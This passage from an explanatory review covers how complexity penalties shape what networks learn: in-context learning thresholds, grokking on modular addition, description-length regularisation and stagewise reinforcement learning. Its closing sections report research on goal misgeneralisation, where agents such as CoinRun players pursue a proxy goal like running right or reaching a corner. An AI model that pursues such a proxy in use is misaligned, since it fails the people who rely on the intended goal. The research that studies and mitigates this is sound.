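Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers trained with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps. They varied the sequence length, the number of dimensions and the network width, giving 72 settings with 11 training runs each. For each setting, they fitted α, γ and ρ to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and used the rest to check the fit.

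With three fitted numbers, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. In classification, its average agreement with the network was 0.92, and for balls and urns the average rank correlation was 0.97. The researchers also measured whether each transformer's outputs were closer to the memorising or the generalising predictor. They did not fit the formula to this measure, but its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.98 or higher in all three families. Holding any of the three numbers constant made the fit worse. Without ρ, the formula penalised complexity much more than the transformers did, and without α it predicted memorising too early.

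The formula also predicts that the time to the crossover grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by training one network on 256 urns for two million steps and another on 512 urns for ten million, with a gradually decreasing learning rate. Both networks eventually switched to memorising, but later than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway through the switch, which the formula does not explain either.

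Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted exponent ρ fell roughly exponentially with width. They behaved as if β in the general cost formula were lower. The networks were tiny, with a hidden size of 64, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds at the size of a language model.

### Who supplies the candidates

Both accounts compare rules that the researchers listed in advance, so they can predict which of those rules a network will use but can't reveal one that nobody thought of. Wurgaft and colleagues could at least detect that an important rule was missing, because they compare complete predictions and the fit would be poor. The fit is poor at the start of training, when the transformers follow neither predictor (in regression, for example, they predict the average). The researchers therefore applied the formula only once a mixture of the two predictors described the network well.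 Marty and colleagues' measure of feature reliance is less likely to expose a missing rule, because a network can depend on a digit's shape in many different ways.

The lengths are also hard to measure. In theory, the right measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can find this in general, because none can always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever produce the right output. Marty and colleagues measured learning speed instead. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, attached any stored tasks, compressed the result with four different file-compression programs and used the size of the smallest file as the length.

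The size of a program's Python file may not reflect how complex the program is for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the two predictors' files were about the same size when the pool was small, yet the transformers clearly memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues concluded that copying a label from the prompt must be harder for a transformer than storing a few items, and multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those conditions. This improved the fit, but they chose the correction after seeing the results. The exponent ρ can hide smaller errors of the same kind in the other conditions. The close fits are therefore good evidence for a penalty that grows with the number of tasks, but weaker evidence that the penalty is description length.

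Carroll and colleagues (2025) described a similar tradeoff between loss and complexity for linear regression. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is based on how the loss changes as the weights move away from a solution and takes the architecture into account. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, however, Carroll and colleagues could not use it to calculate the complexity of the two predictors, so their comparison remained qualitative.

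### Other explanations of the threshold

Later work supports the basic pattern, though its cause is less settled. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold persists when the training tasks have additional structure and does not depend on the test tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified model trained on 10 tasks gets worse at new tasks as training continues, while the same model trained on 100 tasks steadily improves.

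One alternative is a race between circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a computation in a network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from ten possible states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of transition tables. The network has four possible strategies here instead of two, because it can memorise the tables or generalise, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs.

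All the networks first generalised from single states. With few tables, they then switched to memorising. Above a first threshold in the number of tables, they abruptly learned to generalise from pairs, which is the best strategy for new tables. The time this took did not depend on the number of tables, so Gibson and colleagues conclude that the first threshold depends on which circuit forms sooner. Memorising presumably takes longer when there are more tables to store. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model of documents on different topics. The amount of data needed for the in-context solution does not depend on the number of topics, and with enough topics that solution appears first and lasts longer before a specialised one replaces it.

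Gibson and colleagues also found evidence of a second threshold, above which the network never switches to memorising. As the number of tables approached this threshold, the period of generalisation grew roughly with the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance quadrupled the period. They attribute this to limited capacity, because above the threshold the network could not reliably store and retrieve any of the tables.

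Raventós and colleagues claimed that above the task-diversity threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks approached both predictors, and the memorising one faster. Under their formula, a network eventually memorises if doing so lowers the training loss at all. But if the network's storage is limited, it can keep generalising permanently even though memorising would lower the loss. A run that ends too early looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires very long training or directly examining what the network has stored.

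*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The paper analyses linear regression with kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and cannot learn new ones. Like the networks that fit simple rules first, these machines learn low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones. They first predict from the average of the training tasks, then learn a degree-three term that multiplies each earlier output by its input and by the new input. For example, in one dimension, if each output is twice its input and the squared inputs average 1, the products of inputs and outputs average 2, which is the hidden weight. This works for any task, so the machine generalises at that point.

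The higher-degree terms depend on details of the training pool such as whether it is lopsided or has unusually many extreme tasks. Learning these terms pulls the predictions towards the nearest training task. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its average and spread, so the more closely the pool resembles one, the less these later terms add. A large random sample from a Gaussian usually resembles it closely. On this view, a larger pool delays memorising only because it is more Gaussian.

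Turnbull and Simon tested this by changing how the tasks in the pool were arranged without adding more. In three dimensions they used only four tasks, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in all directions. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not begun to memorise them after a billion samples.

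The researchers also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks each. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are compared with a Gaussian. With an ordinary random pool, the transformer first generalised and then memorised. When the researchers reduced the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value, memorising began later, and when they removed it, the transformer kept generalising throughout training. The memorising predictor's performance differed only slightly between pools.

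The results from these transformers are hard to explain if complexity is measured by file size. All the pools contained 256 tasks with eight numbers each, so the number of stored values cannot explain why memorising began at different times. A complexity penalty could still explain the results if it measured the degree of the polynomial the network has to learn. Such a penalty would be closer to the frequency bias of ReLU networks than to description length. However, Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they leave open whether it extends to nonlinear tasks or natural language.

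## Penalties on weights: when a cost favours an exact algorithm

Most of the complexity costs described so far pushed a learner towards an approximation, such as a single-cue rule or a habit. A complexity cost can also push a network towards an exact procedure, if that procedure fits the data with the smallest penalty. The best-studied case is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early and learns to handle new ones much later.

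The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

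### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle. On a simplified clock with seven hours, for example, each hour is a turn of 51.4°, so 5 is 257.1° and 4 is 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. This is the position of 2, the correct answer to 5 + 4 on this clock.

The network does this with multiplication and addition. Its first layer converts each number into the sine and cosine of its angle. The middle layers combine these with the identity

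cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for the sine. In the example, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The last layer scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum. The correct answer scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other answers have negative scores.

On a clock with 113 hours, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, too close to the correct answer's 1 for a confident prediction. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, each with a different turn per hour, and adds up the scores. If the seven-hour clock also uses turns of 102.9° per hour, the correct answer's total is 2 and the best wrong answer's is 0.40.

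The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its outputs made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The same calculation works for any pair of inputs, including pairs that were not in the training data. Not every network learns the same version of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers, and that different training settings produced different circuits.

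The network changed gradually, although its accuracy on new pairs jumped late in training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at each stage of training and measured how much this worsened the predictions on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on the rotation algorithm, although it still did badly on new pairs. It generalised only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. The sum of the squared weights fell during the second stage, then sharply during the third, which suggests that weight decay drove the change.

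### What memorising costs in weights

The effect of weight decay is easiest to see with two weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of −1 and 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, so after about ten steps they are close to 0 and 2. The model then fits its one example but gives 8 for 3 + 4. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example equally well, so only weight decay still changes the weights. It spreads the weight over both inputs, as it does with two features that always agree. After a few hundred steps both weights are about 1, and the model gives 7 for 3 + 4.

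Equal weighting is exact here because the task happens to be addition. If the hidden rule had been to double the second number, the same penalty would have moved the model away from that rule.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply similar reasoning to whole circuits. They assume that the network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and that its score for each answer is the sum of the scores from both. Training minimises

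total cost = loss + β × ½ × (weight norm)²

where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Once every training answer is right, the loss can still fall if the correct answer's score rises further above the others, but this takes larger weights. A circuit's *efficiency* is the size of the scores it produces for a given weight norm.

Suppose each point of score adds 50 to the sum of squared weights if it comes from the memorising circuit and 20 if it comes from the generalising one. Moving one point from the memorising circuit to the generalising one reduces the sum by 30 without changing the predictions on the training examples. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss long after the network has fitted its training data.

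The delay in grokking arises because the memorising circuit forms faster than the general one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, a general table that was right everywhere and a memorising table that was right only on the training examples. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened equally fast, the test loss fell from the start.

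Efficiency also depends on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs more weight to produce the same scores as the dataset grows, while the general algorithm already gives the right answer and needs no extra weight. If memorising adds 0.02 to the sum of squares per example for each point of score, its total equals the general algorithm's 20 at 1,000 examples and reaches 50 at 2,500. Weight decay then favours memorising below 1,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*, and the general algorithm above it.

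In Marty and colleagues' two-part code, changing β moved the point at which one rule overtook another, because the longer rule also predicted better. Here both circuits fit the training data equally well, so β multiplies the whole difference between them. The critical size should therefore be the same at any weight decay above zero, though the time to reach the final solution may differ.

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of their output came from the rotation algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but the generalising ones did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

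### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the explanation is right, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of those pairs, using seven subset sizes and ten networks for each. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply below a certain subset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay. This is strong evidence for the theory, since the networks saw no new examples and the rule they had already learned still worked. They found the same pattern in many other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

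Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In theory, either one circuit dominates or the network keeps a mixture of both and generalises only partly, which Varma and colleagues call *semi-grokking*. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended in a clear mixture, and one network settled at 83% accuracy on new pairs. Others generalised partly for a long time before doing so fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs remained at about 55% for ten million passes, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect it had learned a more efficient version of the algorithm.

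These results also show that the critical size depends on the network's starting weights. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

### Grokking without weight decay

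The main objection is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw it in their setting only when they used some form of regularisation. But in a 2023 result summarised in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Kumar and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and saw the weight norm rise as the networks generalised. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

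In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) later found a more mundane reason why grokking often fails without weight decay. They traced it to rounding errors in the softmax, which adds up the exponentials of all the scores to turn them into probabilities. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives 1. Once the correct score leads the others by about 16, rounding removes their exponentials from the sum. The computed loss and the gradient that would raise the correct score are then exactly zero, so the network stops learning from that example.

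The scores get this large because, after a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up its weights. This makes every answer more confident without changing any of them. Weight decay scales the weights down, so it prevents the rounding problem as well as favouring small weights.

Prieto and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the exponential with a function that grows in proportion to the score. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs then generalised without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially. The researchers also modified gradient descent to leave out the part of each step that only scales the weights. With this change, a transformer learning modular subtraction reached 100% accuracy on new pairs within 400 steps, without a long period of memorising.

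Grokking therefore does not require a fall in the weight norm. This does not refute circuit efficiency, because scores relative to the norm can improve even while the norm rises. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof that, in certain networks, once every training answer is right, gradient descent keeps increasing the correct answer's lead in score relative to the size of the weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* mentions another proof, that the rotation algorithm maximises this kind of lead. Gradient descent may thus favour the same solution as weight decay, unless rounding errors stop it first.

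Experiments from 2026 suggest that weight decay still affects how quickly and how reliably a network generalises:

| Study | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) | Addition modulo 10, about 12,000 weights | 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0 |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) | Addition modulo 31 | None of five runs grokked without weight decay in 15,000 passes; every run with it that fitted the training data did |
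| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) | Four-layer network without attention | Ten times more weight decay cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000 |

Weight decay may also help a network keep the general solution. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay learned to generalise but later lost the ability, while one with a small amount remained stable. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) could reconcile the conflicting results. It finds that the weight norm controls the delay before generalisation when the norm sets the scale of the network's function, and that this control weakens or disappears when the network normalises its internal values. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that penalties on other measures of weight size can also produce grokking.

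### Penalising bits instead of size

Weight decay led to an exact algorithm for modular addition, but on other tasks it can move a network away from one. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared weight decay with a penalty on description length in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Their recurrent networks predicted the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One of these languages is aⁿbⁿ, where every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so the network has to count.

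For each language, the researchers started a search from a population that included a perfect network, one whose predicted probabilities matched the grammar, and checked whether the search kept it. With the description-length penalty, the search minimised the total length of a two-part code, made up of the network and the corrections to its predictions on the training data. The network's length counts its units, their connections and activation functions, and each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes far fewer bits than a weight of 0.02234, which is written as 1117/50,000.

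Gradient descent cannot minimise this total because a tiny change in a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, so the length has no useful slope. Binz and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring length through noise, which can change smoothly. Abudy and colleagues instead used a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly picks two networks at random and replaces the one that has the higher total with a randomly changed copy of the other. The search ran on hundreds of separate populations that occasionally exchanged members, for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours.

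They ran the same search with an L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values), an L2 penalty (the sum of their squares, as in weight decay), and no penalty. Without a penalty, they still limited each network to three times the description length of the perfect one. The table shows, in per cent, how much worse each selected network's test-set score was than the best possible score.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
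| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one type | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two types | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Simple English sentences | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The other searches moved away from the perfect network because it did not have the lowest loss on the training data. In the aⁿbⁿ grammar, an a follows another a 70% of the time, but in a finite sample the share might be 72%. A network that reproduces the 72% fits the sample better than the true grammar does. Encoding such chance deviations takes extra bits, and the description-length penalty for those bits outweighed the improvement in fit.

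A network with a small gap in the table may still have learned a wrong rule. The test weights each string by how often the grammar produces it, and strings with more than 20 a's make up less than 0.1% of aⁿbⁿ. The network selected under L1 had a gap of only 0.2% on this language, yet it gave zero probability to a symbol that does occur.

A second experiment started with a population of copies of the perfect network and let the search change only their weights. L2 now did as well as description length on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but its gap was still 11.2% for two types of bracket and 39.3% for the English sentences, so the network's structure was only part of the problem.

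Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent without the description-length penalty, starting from perfect networks for three of the languages. Test performance got worse in every case, though sometimes by a tiny amount. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the gap grew to 2.1% with L2 and 0.1% with no penalty. L2 probably did more harm because the perfect network needed some large weights to make sharp distinctions. But the experiment tested only one strength of each penalty, and a weaker one might have done less harm.

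### Small weights or short descriptions

Weight norm and description length can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. For aⁿbⁿ, description length favours the perfect network, which takes 139 bits compared with 600 for the network selected under L2. Weight decay favours the L2 network because its squared weights sum to 2.9, compared with 15.0 for the perfect network. The two costs also ranked the perfect and L2 networks in opposite orders for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the nested additions and the English sentences.

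The difference arises because weight decay penalises a weight's square, while the other penalty depends on how long the weight is to write down. Replacing a weight of 0.1 with 0.02234 cuts its square to a twentieth but makes its fraction much longer. A network can therefore store a lot of information in the digits of small weights with little penalty under weight decay. Conversely, a weight of 100 is short to write down but has a square of 10,000.

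The number of bits also depends on the coding scheme. Gradient descent without a penalty barely changed the performance of the perfect aⁿbⁿ network, but it raised the description length of its weights from 274 bits to about 5,500, because small adjustments turned simple fractions into ones with many more digits. Hinton and van Camp's noise-based measure would not count most of those extra digits if rounding them off did not change the predictions.

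Abudy and colleagues tested only small recurrent networks, and the genetic search would be hard to scale up. They propose developing a smooth approximation of the penalty for use with gradient descent.

### When the exact rule is cheapest

A complexity penalty favours an exact algorithm when the regularity in the data has a short description. Storing the answers to the 3,800 or so training pairs in Nanda and colleagues' experiment would take about 26,000 bits. Specifying the five frequencies takes about 22 bits, plus a fixed number for the procedure that uses them. No simple approximation competes with the algorithm either, because a rule that reads only one of the two numbers is right in only 1 of 113 cases.

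Many tasks have solutions that fall between memorising and an exact rule. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation depends on the absence of such intermediate circuits, and they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Language models, for example, often do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules.

A penalty favours a heuristic when the exact solution is long and an approximation predicts nearly as well. This happened even with the description-length penalty in Abudy and colleagues' experiments. For strings with two types of bracket, the search over weights alone found an exact network of 490 bits. The search that could also change the structure settled on an approximate network of 327 bits. The approximate network needed only about 9 more bits to correct its predictions on the training data, so its total was lower. If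 the corrections grow in proportion to the data, the exact network would have the lower total with about 19 times as much data.

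## Reinforcement learning: from simple policies to complex ones, and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent can also start with a simple policy and later replace it with a more complex one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a trade-off like the one in the two-part code, but with lost reward in place of prediction errors. An agent whose training ends too early keeps the simple policy. This may be one reason some agents pursue a *proxy goal*, which coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

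### Regret and the local learning coefficient

*Regret* is the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy and the average reward the agent earns. If the best policy averages 0.9 per episode and the agent averages 0.7, the agent's regret is 0.2.

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set to get a given result. Suppose someone draws random weights near a solution and keeps only those whose regret is within *t* of the solution's. As *t* shrinks, the share kept falls roughly in proportion to t^λ, so it falls faster when λ is higher.

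If a single weight has an error of *w* and regret rises as w², regret stays within the tolerance *t* when *w* is between −√t and √t, so λ is 1/2. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller then shrinks this range to a tenth of its size. If regret rises as w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the range shrinks to about a third. If the weight doesn't affect regret, λ is 0. In the simplest models, λ is therefore half the number of weights that affect regret. In neural networks, weights interact in more complicated ways, so researchers have to estimate λ.

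The coefficient is closely related to the bits-back argument. The share of draws that pass is a prior probability, so it takes about λ ln n nats to describe a solution to within a tolerance of 1/n.

### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights. After *n* episodes, the probability of each setting is proportional to

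prior probability × exp(−n × estimated regret)

This is a *generalised posterior*, which has the form of Bayes' rule but uses regret in place of the probability of the data. The episodes may come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to episodes that the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce.

Elliott and colleagues prove that with enough episodes, and under certain conditions, the learner concentrates on the region of weights with the lowest

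total cost = n × regret + λ ln n

if smaller terms are ignored. Dividing by *n* gives the general cost formula with β = (ln n)/n, where Marty and colleagues had 1/N. The extra factor of ln n appears because more data calls for more precise weights, which take longer to describe.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a coefficient of 5, while a complex one has a regret of 0.05 and a coefficient of 30.

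| Episodes | Cost of the simple policy | Cost of the complex policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 131 | 211 |
| 1,100 | 255 | 265 |
| 1,250 | 286 | 276 |
| 5,000 | 1,043 | 506 |

The costs are equal at about 1,180 episodes, where n/ln n = (30 − 5)/(0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 167. The switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on the costs. At 1,100 episodes the learner favours the simple policy by about 24,000 to 1, and at 1,250 it favours the complex one by about 10,000 to 1.

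The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if the environment involves no chance and the network can represent the best policy, but not in a game where a bad move can succeed by luck. For suboptimal policies, such as both in the example, the proof also requires a limit on the noise in the estimated regret, which has to be checked case by case.

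A larger gap is that gradient descent keeps only one setting of the weights at a time, and nobody has proved that it ends up in the regions the generalised posterior favours. Elliott and colleagues therefore use the formula to make predictions. If gradient descent behaves similarly, regret should fall in sudden steps, and λ should rise at each step.

### A mouse that learns in stages

They tested this with a mouse looking for cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese on step *T* is γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1 (0.98 in the main experiment), so shorter paths give a larger reward. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the training episodes and in a random place in the other 60%. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with plain policy gradients. The environment has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate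 the policy's regret exactly.

The network stayed at one policy for a long time, then changed quickly to another. The table shows the average coefficient at each stage across 25 networks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the state | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
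| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

At stage 2, the mouse never moves down or right, so it can reach a randomly placed cheese in only 29% of cases. Its success rate is about 58% when episodes with the cheese in the corner are included. Elliott and colleagues call the pattern "opposing staircases" because regret falls in steps as the coefficient rises in steps.

The timing partly supports the theory. When γ is closer to 1, wasted moves matter less, so stage 2 has less of an advantage over stage 1 and should begin later. A formula fitted to the results puts the start of stage 2 at about 740 training steps with γ = 0.97 and 990 with γ = 0.98. With γ = 0.99 and at least 60% of cheese placements random, networks skipped stage 2. But the formula also puts the start of stage 2 later when more placements are random, although Elliott and colleagues expected this to increase the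 incentive to leave stage 1.

The coefficients are rough estimates. To get them, the researchers let the weights vary around their trained values, with a pull towards low regret, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. A coefficient of 329 means that regret rose by about 0.33 on average, when the highest possible reward is 1. That is a large disturbance, whereas the coefficient is defined by very small ones. The ranking of the stages is probably more reliable than the numbers.

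The experiment also does not show that gradient descent makes the trade-off in the formula. Networks that learn fast features before slow ones would also go from simple to complex. The experiment used only one small environment, with settings chosen because they often produced all three stages.

### Simple without being short

The network's policy for "go to the cheese" had a much higher coefficient than its policy for "go to the corner", even though the first goal takes no more words to state. A solution's complexity by this measure can be higher or lower than one would expect from the length of its program.

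Error correction can make a program longer but lower its coefficient. Suppose a computer misreads each symbol of a program with a small probability ε, and the loss is the squared probability of a wrong output. The error probabilities play the role of the weights. If the program reads a symbol once and depends on it, the loss is ε², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program reads the symbol three times and uses the majority result, an error requires two misreadings, which has a probability of about 3ε². The loss is then about 9ε⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4.

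A program of 20 symbols without this protection has a coefficient of 10. Suppose we protect those symbols by adding six unprotected ones to organise the voting. The program now has 26 symbols and takes longer to run, but its coefficient falls to 20/4 + 6/2 = 8. Other things being equal, the idealised learner would prefer the longer program because more of the settings around it work.

The coefficient also depends on how the network represents a policy. In every run of the cheese experiment, it gradually fell during stage 3 although the policy hardly changed, apparently because gradient descent was finding less delicate ways to produce the same behaviour. Policy complexity would have stayed about the same, since it depends only on what the mouse does.

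### When the goal is the shortcut

If the cheese experiment had stopped during stage 2, the mouse would have ended up preferring the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already reported such preferences in fully trained agents. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to earn points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, it was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach.

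The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They also found it in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
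| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

An agent can reach the coin without looking for it, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

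The basic test also doesn't show whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its policy better. Their training method also uses a critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had thus learned different proxies from the same rewards.

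Calling "move right" a goal is a claim about behaviour. In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely an agent's path was if the agent was pursuing a goal with how likely the same path was under policies that have no goal. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for an agent that had memorised its route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation requires a list of possible goals in advance and quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

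In CoinRun, a little variety in training was enough to change the result. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

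### Rare levels and the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in only a few training levels. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels, so reward lost only in rare levels has little effect on that average.

Suppose one policy follows the proxy, losing nothing on ordinary levels but 0.5 on separating levels, while another pursues the intended goal imperfectly and loses 0.01 on every level. If 1% of levels are separating, the proxy policy has lower average regret (0.005 against 0.01) but far higher worst-case regret (0.5 against 0.01).

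The paper's first theorem generalises the point about averages. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on separating levels. Its average regret is therefore no higher than the share of separating levels. If that share is 1% and training stops anywhere within 2% of the best average reward, training can end with this policy. If 90% of levels are separating once the agent is in use, and a proxy policy can lose more than 0.5 on each, the theorem guarantees that some policy acceptable in training loses more than 0.45 on average in use. It does not establish that training will find that policy.

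The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose worst regret on any level is lowest. A policy within 2% of the best by this standard has an average regret of at most 2% under any mixture of the possible levels. A proxy policy with a regret of 0.5 on even one level cannot qualify, however rare that level is. The guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level, that separating levels are available for training, and that the reward is right in them.

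Maximising the worst-case reward would not have the same effect, because an adversary trained to lower the agent's score can choose unsolvable levels, from which the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in one of their mazes, around 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable for most training mixtures. Regret avoids the problem because even the best policy scores zero on an unsolvable level, so the agent's regret there is zero.

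### Training against an adversary

In practice, the adversary is a program that looks for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared a method that replays such levels with one that also makes edited copies of them. Their baseline was *domain randomisation*, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. They tested the methods in three mazes. The proxy goal was to reach the top-left corner in one, to reach a dish that usually held the cheese in another, and to collect keys rather than open chests in the third.

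With domain randomisation, agents followed the proxy unless separating levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of training levels were separating. When the researchers gave the editing method the exact best score for every level, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three mazes, even with only one separating level in 100,000.

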